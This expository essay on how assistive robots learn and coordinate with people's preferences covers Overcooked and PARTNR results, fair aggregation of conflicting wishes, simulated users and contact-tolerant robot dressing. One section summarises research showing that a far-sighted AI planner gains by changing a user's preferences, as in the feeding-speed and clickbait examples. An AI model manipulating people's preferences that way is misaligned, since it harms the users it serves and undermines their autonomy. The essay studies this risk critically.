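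This matters more for assistive robots than one would guess from the points. An agent that maximises soups per minute treats the tomatoes as a mistake, but the player prefers them, and a helper should follow that preference.

*CoMeDi*, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains partners to follow different conventions from one another, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. In tests with people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method that scored significantly higher on average than the 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner.

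But almost all of this research trained and tested agents in the same kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use *Overcooked* to study unfamiliar partners and only a handful that also vary the kitchen. A home robot has to work with a new person in a new kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn habits that work more widely.

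The method of Zhang and colleagues, CECP, varies both:

1. It trains a set of partners by self-play, each in many computer-generated kitchens, and keeps copies from different stages of training.
2. It trains the final agent with those partners, again in many kitchens.
3. During that training, the agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. It can do this well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

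In a simpler task, where two players had to meet at the same spot, agents trained in varied settings but only with themselves did well in new settings. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as CECP. Even with varied training settings, they had developed habits that a new partner did not share.

Seventy-three people then played with six agents in two of the original kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it hadn't. Players also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The test supports training on both kinds of variety, at least for games. It doesn't cover the tomato problem, because the players were all trying to deliver as many dishes as they could.

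Prediction can help the person too. The system in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) draws arrows and icons on the *Overcooked* screen to show where the agent will probably go next, so the player can step aside before they collide.

### Predicting how people will react

A person's next move also depends on what the robot does. If a robot rolls towards a doorway, someone coming the other way may stop or speed up. A robot that treats her path as fixed will either wait too long or fail to predict what she does. Game theory lets the robot account for her reaction when it plans.

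In Robohub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), Hu describes robots that plan what they will learn along with where they will move. Such a robot considers how its next action would change its uncertainty about the person.

Suppose the robot gains 2 points by going through the doorway first if the woman lets it pass, loses 10 if they block each other, and scores 0 if it waits. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she will let it pass. Going straight ahead scores an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so waiting is better. But the robot could also edge forward, losing 0.2 points, and watch how she reacts. If her reaction reliably shows whether she will give way, edging forward scores an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the robot should do that.

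A robot that plans this way can become pushy. If people usually step back when it edges forward, it will learn to edge forward, and someone with a walking frame will have to stop at every door. The designer has to include her inconvenience in the robot's calculations. Hu also argues that statistics alone can't ensure safety. He asks whether it would be acceptable for a self-driving car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and calls for firm guarantees under stated conditions, with learning used to make the robot faster within those guarantees.

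### PARTNR: household chores with a language model

*Overcooked* is a flat grid with one kind of task. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test of household teamwork, with 100,000 written tasks in 60 simulated houses. Some tasks have a required order, such as clearing the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates. Others include steps that only the human can do, such as washing dishes.

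The researchers first had language models control both a robot and a simulated person. In one condition, a single model made the decisions for both. In another, each had its own model and had to work out what the other was doing. All three teams below finished 73% or 74% of their tasks, but they needed different numbers of simulation steps:

| Who plans | Average steps |
|---|---|
| One model for a single worker | 2,519 |
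| One model for both workers | 2,298 |
| A separate model for each worker | 3,295 |

Two workers with separate planners were slower than one worker alone. They repeated jobs their partner had already done or moved things that didn't need moving. The single planner avoided this, but it also decided every move of the simulated person, which no planner can do with a real person.

Then 129 people took part, steering a figure through the simulated house:

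| Team | Tasks completed | Average steps | Share of work done by the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 93% | 3,047 | |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and a robot with a large language model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and a robot with a smaller, specially trained model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

A second person sped up the work, but a robot slowed it down. Slow responses are a more likely cause than wasted effort. The team with the smaller model, which responded 8.6 times as fast as the large one, needed fewer steps. In human pairs, 15% of actions contributed nothing, compared with 12% or 13% in the teams with a robot.

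Someone who tires easily might prefer the smaller model, even though the task took 13% longer with it, because the robot did a quarter of the work.

The large model in these results was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and current models may coordinate better. But even with a better model, PARTNR's measure of success will still leave out how the person would have wanted the task done, as do the grading rules in Figure's home tests.

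### Teaching a team of robots

The owner of three household robots can't guide them all at once. *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026), a summary of Mattson's doctoral work, describes a method called Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, or R2BC, in which a person demonstrates the task with each robot in turn. Mattson reports that R2BC did more than three times as well as several other ways for one person to teach a team.

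R2BC needs consistent demonstrations. If the owner steers a robot to the left of the table half the time and to the right the other half, a simple imitator may average the two and drive into the table. The robots can also drift into situations that no demonstration covered, where small mistakes build up. Mattson plans to use more advanced imitation methods and to combine demonstrations with corrections and preferences. He had yet to run his planned tests with human participants, so it is too early to say how tiring this kind of teaching is.

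People can also teach a team by judging it as a whole. In Mattson's earlier work on swarms of simple robots, people compared examples of group behaviour, and a network learned which behaviours look alike. This avoids the need for a description of what every robot did, which would get longer with each robot added.

Ideally, an owner wouldn't have to teach every robot the same preference. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown showed in 2024 that a reward function learned from people's preferences can work on robots with different bodies, including ones it has never been used on. This is possible when the reward scores what happens to the objects instead of how the motors turn. A preference for carrying cups upright can then transfer from a table-mounted arm to a humanoid, even though the two move differently.

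Other preferences depend on the robot's body. A diner who accepts a light robot arm 25 centimetres from her face may want a 30-kilogram humanoid to stay a metre away. The humanoid could start with the distance she accepted for the arm, add a margin, and ask her about it, since she hasn't yet had the chance to form a preference about this machine.

### When several people want different things

A robot that serves several people has to decide whose time to use and whose wishes to follow. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a nursing robot collected medicines while two people, one in the room and one at a remote screen, solved Sudoku puzzles. When the robot failed, it had to interrupt one of them for help. In a study with 20 participants, the total time was significantly shorter when the robot chose whom to ask than when it alternated between them.

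But the efficient choice may mean repeatedly interrupting the same capable person. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) distinguishes fairness by ability, where people do what they are best at, from fairness by preference, where they do what they prefer. In the kitchen example, having the woman chop is fair by ability but not by preference.

When two people's preferences conflict directly, the robot needs a rule for combining them. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and each scores three times for vacuuming from 0 to 10:

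| Time | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Noon | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Evening | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the sum of their scores vacuums every morning, which makes Ben miserable, while one that protects whoever is worse off vacuums at noon. Alternating between morning and evening gives each of them 5.5 on average, which is better for both than noon. Averaging people's preferences before choosing what to do could be worse than any of these. If one diner wants the fork from the left and another from the right, the average weight is zero, and the robot will act as if the side doesn't matter.

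The sum also assumes that Ana's 10 means the same as Ben's 10. If the robot asks for scores, either of them can exaggerate. If it learns from their choices, a wrong assumption about how consistent they are can favour one of them. Suppose both value their favourite option 2 points above the alternative. Ana picks hers 88% of the time, but Ben has a tremor and sometimes presses the wrong button, so he picks his only 73% of the time. A robot that assumes both are equally consistent will conclude that the difference is worth 2 points to Ana and 1 to Ben, and will give Ben's wishes half as much weight as Ana's.

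The robot could rescale everyone's scores to the same range, but then a mild preference would count as much as a strong one. Taking turns needs no common scale, which makes it a good default for decisions that come up often.

As with the mother and daughter at lunch, how the fork approaches Ben's mouth is up to Ben and shouldn't be included in the sum. People can't take turns on other choices, such as which shelf the glasses go on. If Ben can't reach the top shelf, his physical need comes first.

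## What limits closed-loop systems today

Closed-loop robots have four main limits today. A robot can change the preference it is trying to learn. Developers often test robots on simulated people who behave exactly as the algorithm assumes. Caution can stop a robot from moving at all. Most studies are short, small and done with people who don't need the robot's help.

### When the robot changes what the person likes

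Suppose a woman rates slow feeding 8 out of 10 and fast feeding 5. A robot feeds her fast for a month anyway, and afterwards she rates slow feeding 6 and fast feeding 9. Should the robot follow her old ratings or her new ones?

Most of the methods described so far can't answer this, because they assume that her reward function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind θ (theta) that she could be in. The robot's action can then change θ as well as the world:

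$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here *T* gives the probability of the next state *s* and the next θ after action *a*. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the reward functions she could come to have. The feeding example is normatively ambiguous because her old ratings favour slow feeding by 3 points and her new ones favour fast feeding by 3.

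Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose ratings count. The table shows how each applies to the example, assuming that without the robot's influence she would get slow feeding and her ratings would stay the same, and that her new ratings last.

| Ratings that count | Speed in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at each moment | Fast, if the robot plans five months ahead or more | The robot gains by changing her ratings |
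| Her ratings at the end | Fast, even over one month | Nothing she wanted earlier counts |
| Her ratings at the start | Slow | She can't change her mind |
| The ratings she would have had without the robot | Slow | The robot can't help her improve on them |
| Her ratings at each moment, but the robot may not alter how they develop | Slow | The robot may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her current ratings, looking one step ahead | Slow | The robot overlooks delayed harm |
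| One set of ratings that somebody judges to be correct | Depends on the judgement | Somebody has to make it |
| All of them, so every possible rating must score the plan at least as high as inaction | Slow | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

The first row gives five months because fast feeding loses 3 points in the first month, when she still has her old ratings, and gains 1 point in every later month. It draws level after four months and is ahead after five. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, a robot that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

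Planning less far ahead removes that incentive but can create another. In their example, a website shows clickbait because people click on it today. This makes people trust the site less tomorrow, but a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that.

Whether it is safer to serve her ratings from the start depends on when the robot first asks for them. If it first asks after the month of fast feeding, it will keep feeding her fast. If her taste later drifted back, it would feed her fast until she liked that again. Asking again every few months may not help, because by then she would rate fast feeding highly each time. Serving a person's original wishes can also turn out badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original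 ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates it.

Nobody can tell from the ratings alone which change is legitimate. Perhaps fast feeding alarmed the woman at first, and then she found she enjoyed food that was still warm. Or perhaps she has given up talking at meals because the next spoonful always arrives too soon. Her ratings could be identical in both cases, but most people would welcome the first change and regret the second.

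For something like feeding speed, a reasonable rule is to let the robot follow a change in the user's ratings but not plan to cause one. It would start slow, because that is what she wants, and the 9 she might later give fast feeding would not count as a reason to speed up. If she asks to try fast feeding for two weeks, the robot should agree, since she has then chosen to risk a change in her taste. The drawback is that if she never asks, she may never find out that she would have liked fast feeding better.

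Carroll and colleagues use only toy examples and assume that the robot knows how people's reward functions change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Several of their answers also compare the robot with one that does nothing, but a feeding robot has no neutral option. If it doesn't feed her, she goes hungry, and if it does, it has to pick a speed. Her caregiver's usual pace might be the best available baseline.

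*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers limit how much a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total over a set period. One suggested measure of the shift is the distance between the probabilities of the person's choices before and after. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 1, the woman would choose fast feeding 5% of the time before the month and 95% after it, a shift of about 0.9. A limit of 0.1 a month would have stopped the robot early. But the limit applies equally to changes she would welcome, and the robot can enforce it only if it can measure her preferences accurately and distinguish its own influence from other influences that month.

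Some evidence suggests that using a machine changes what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so these experiments can't show whether the shift lasts. The same thing may have happened to the man who decided, after a week with a feeding robot at home, that food deserved his full attention.

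### Simulated people who behave as the algorithm assumes

Developers can simulate a diner eating thousands of meals overnight, but they have to program how she chooses. They often use the same noisy-rational formula that the robot uses to interpret her choices. The test then shows only whether the robot can recover her preferences when its assumption about how she chooses is true.

Suppose a cook values mushrooms 2 points more than olives, and the olives are always on her right. A simulated cook with β = 1 takes the mushrooms 88% of the time, and the robot's estimate gets closer to the truth as it observes more choices. A real cook might choose by taste only half the time and otherwise reach without thinking for whatever is on her right. She would then take the mushrooms only 44% of the time, so the robot would infer that she slightly prefers olives and become more certain of this with more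 data.

PIE was far less accurate with real people than with simulated cooks that used PIE's own formula, although the real people also made fewer pizzas.

Having a language model play the person, as in COOPERA, removes this circularity because the model doesn't choose by the robot's formula, but it introduces other distortions. In the largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people worked through 165 text-based tasks with an AI agent, and 31 language-model simulators then played the users. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar to one another and rarely sounded frustrated or vague, so the agents succeeded more often than they did with real people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback, so a robot that learned from them would get too few complaints.

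*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a constant. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

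Neither comparison was about learning preferences, but Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested algorithms that infer a preference over repeated interactions. They ran the test with 30 people and with GPT-4o simulating participants, and found hints of bias and shallow judgement that kept the model from simulating people accurately. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

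The results are more encouraging in tasks that resemble household help. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people worked with three unnamed assistants in a simulated kitchen. Simulated users reproduced most of the differences between people, and came particularly close on trust in the assistant and feelings about interruptions. However, they spoke to the assistant much more often than people did. The researchers suspect this is because the software keeps prompting simulated users to decide whether to speak. This error is serious for a robot that learns from what people tell it, since a busy cook may say almost nothing.

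*PACT* (2026), which is about a robot that asks questions while it helps, checks its simulated people in two ways. In the first, real people recognised the same simulated person across different behaviours 76% of the time, and matched behaviour to a description of the person's traits 71% of the time. This shows that the simulated people are consistent, but not that they are realistic. The second check is more informative because it compares simulated intentions with those of real people, scoring how similar they are in meaning. The score was 0.81 when the simulation had the person's own profile, 0.55 when it had a generic one and 0.52 when it had somebody else's. A profile therefore does bring the simulated intentions closer to the person's, but this check doesn't test whether the simulation also captures how the person likes things done.

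Language models can't yet replace the questionnaires either. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) had the language model behind a social robot fill in standard questionnaires about the robot's conversations, and concluded that the model's ratings are probably not enough on their own.

An assistant can still learn useful ways of asking questions from simulated users who imitate people imperfectly, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). When real people used the trained assistant, they answered fewer questions than before, an effect that the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. They propose building this into the next simulation, so that a small number of real people can improve a large number of simulated ones.

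Comparing simulated users with real ones seems to be the best remedy available, provided the comparison covers the whole range of behaviour. Suppose half of all diners complain at the first bad bite and the other half never complain. A simulator in which every diner complains roughly half the time gets the average right, and each complaint may sound human, but it includes nobody who never complains. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups behaviours into clusters and compares how often real and simulated users fall into each, which would reveal that the silent diners are missing. Developers can also simulate people who break the robot's assumptions, as Candon and colleagues did when they gave their robot the wrong β.

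### When caution stops the robot

A robot that dresses someone can't predict exactly where her arm will be a second from now, but it can predict a region that will very probably contain it. The less information the robot has about how she moves, the larger that region is. If the robot must never touch her, it has to stay out of the whole region.

A robot can't dress someone while staying outside the predicted region if that region is too large. Suppose the armhole of a jacket lets the gripper be at most 8 centimetres from the person's arm, but the robot's predictions put the edge of the region 10 centimetres away. No position satisfies both conditions, so the robot stops and leaves the person with one arm in a sleeve, even though there is no particular danger.

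Li (2025), in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, changes the definition of safety. A movement counts as safe if it avoids contact or if any contact would be gentle. The thesis estimates the force of an impact as

$$\Omega = \frac{(e+1)\,\lVert v_R - v_H \rVert}{\dfrac{1}{m_R} + \dfrac{1}{m_H}}$$

where *v<sub>R</sub>* and *v<sub>H</sub>* are the velocities of the robot and the person's hand, *m<sub>R</sub>* and *m<sub>H</sub>* are their masses, and *e* describes how strongly they bounce apart. The designer sets the highest acceptable value of Ω (omega).

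Ω depends on the difference between the two velocities, so the robot may touch a moving arm if the robot moves along with it. For example, assume invented masses of 4 kilograms for the robot and 2 kilograms for the arm, no bounce, and a limit of 1 on Ω. If the robot moves at half a metre a second towards an arm at rest, Ω is 0.67, which is within the limit. If the arm also moves towards the robot at that speed, Ω rises to 1.33 and exceeds the limit. If both move in the same direction at the same speed, Ω is 0.

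The robot doesn't know the arm's velocity in advance either, so it predicts a region for that too. A plan has to be safe for everything in the predicted regions. It also has to end with the robot at rest, so if the robot can't find a new plan, it finishes the last safe one and stops. Meanwhile it keeps observing the arm, which makes its predictions more precise.

#### The dressing test

Li had a robot pull a sleeveless jacket up one person's arm. The person's fist was already in the armhole, and the robot began with 16 data points from two occasions on which the person had put the jacket on without help. The robot ran once under each condition:

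| Largest allowed distance from the arm | Gentle contact allowed | All contact forbidden | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 29.3 s | 223.5 s | 87% |
| 8.5 cm | 23.2 s | 87.0 s | 73% |
| 9 cm | 22.6 s | 25.8 s | 12% |

The thesis reports that allowing contact cut dressing time by 78%, which matches the total of the three rows (75 seconds against 336). But the saving depends almost entirely on the size of the armhole. An armhole one centimetre larger reduces the saving from 87% to 12%, because the robot that avoids contact then has room to move. Without the tightest armhole, the total saving would be 59%. The result is good evidence that forbidding contact can paralyse a robot in a tight space, but only weak evidence of how much time a typical user would save.

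Li calls the test a case study and leaves a full user study for later. The robot had the shoulder's position, and the method assumed that the shoulder stayed still and the elbow never bent. The result also seems to be older than the thesis, since *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) had already presented the method with the same three armhole sizes.

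The guarantee that the robot is safe with high probability also has conditions, most importantly that the person moves smoothly, even during contact. Li considers this a strong assumption but a realistic one when the robot is slow and gives way under pressure. It is least realistic for people with spasms or a tremor, who are among those most likely to need help with dressing.

Caution also hinders a robot less when the robot has better information. Elsewhere in the thesis, Li uses the forces at the gripper to estimate the position of an elbow that the camera can't see. The robot computes a box that should contain the elbow. In the dressing experiments, the boxes were much smaller than those earlier methods needed and contained the elbow 92% of the time, but the elbow was outside the box in the other 8% of cases.

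Newer work no longer assumes that people will hold their arm straight and cooperate. In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on demonstrations with people who kept still. During dressing, the robot estimates the arm's movement from successive camera views and adjusts its path. In a study with nine people, three types of garment and six patterns of arm movement, it got further with the dressing than the comparison methods, and participants found it more comfortable and less restrictive.

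A limit on force prevents injury, but people also differ in how much contact they want, and where. One person may not mind a gripper resting on her forearm, while another can't bear it near her neck. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a robot that learns such preferences for contact along its whole arm. An older control method exceeded the force limits about three times as often as this one. The robot pauses to learn in a simulation of the scene, at first for about 52 seconds and later for about 30. Such pauses are tolerable during a wash but would be long for someone being helped into a jacket.

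### Preferences over weeks

Half of the studies in the German Aerospace Center review had fewer than 25 participants, and the home tests of feeding robots lasted five days. Small groups are a particular problem for preference research because they can miss unusual preferences. If one person in ten wants something different from everyone else, a study with 12 participants has a 28% chance of including none of these people, and a study with six has a 53% chance.

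Short studies can also miss how preferences change. On the first day, someone may like a robot because it is new, or want it to move slowly because it frightens her, and both feelings can fade. Li predicts, but has not shown, that a person who at first prefers slow, careful movements may later want faster and more independent help.

Very few studies have followed users of assistive robots over time, according to *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026). In that study, blind participants used a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. The study tracked how much of their social interaction participants left to the robot as they got used to it. If that changes with practice, a robot shouldn't treat an answer from the first week as permanent.

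Researchers have not settled how long such a study should last, and the answer depends on the setting. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study of chatbots, cites earlier research that recommends at least four weeks because people's reactions don't always change steadily. For example, enthusiasm may drop in the second week and recover in the fourth.

Longer studies at home are possible. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), participants took home Blossom, the small tabletop robot from Dennler and colleagues' gesture study, and spent six weeks using it for cognitive behavioural therapy exercises. The evaluation mainly tested whether the system worked and kept recording, but it also logged every change of settings, which is an easy way to track preferences without asking participants about them.

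*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) worked with people with paralysis, whom assistive robots are meant to help. They described in their own words how fast a Stretch robot should move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stop, using speech, text or another method that suited them. A hidden person operated the robot's arm so that the robot's mistakes wouldn't affect the answers. The study left out feeding and direct handovers, which involve the closest contact and where a wrong guess about someone's preferences matters most.

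Researchers can't realistically recruit hundreds of people with paralysis for several months, but they can learn from a long study of a few people if they deliberately vary the robot's behaviour. With a participant's consent, a feeding robot could alternate between two slow weeks and two fast ones, and the participant could rate both speeds at the end of each period. If the rating for fast feeding rises steadily throughout the study, the participant is probably getting used to the robot in general. If it rises in the fast weeks and falls in the slow ones, the robot's speed is probably changing what the participant likes.
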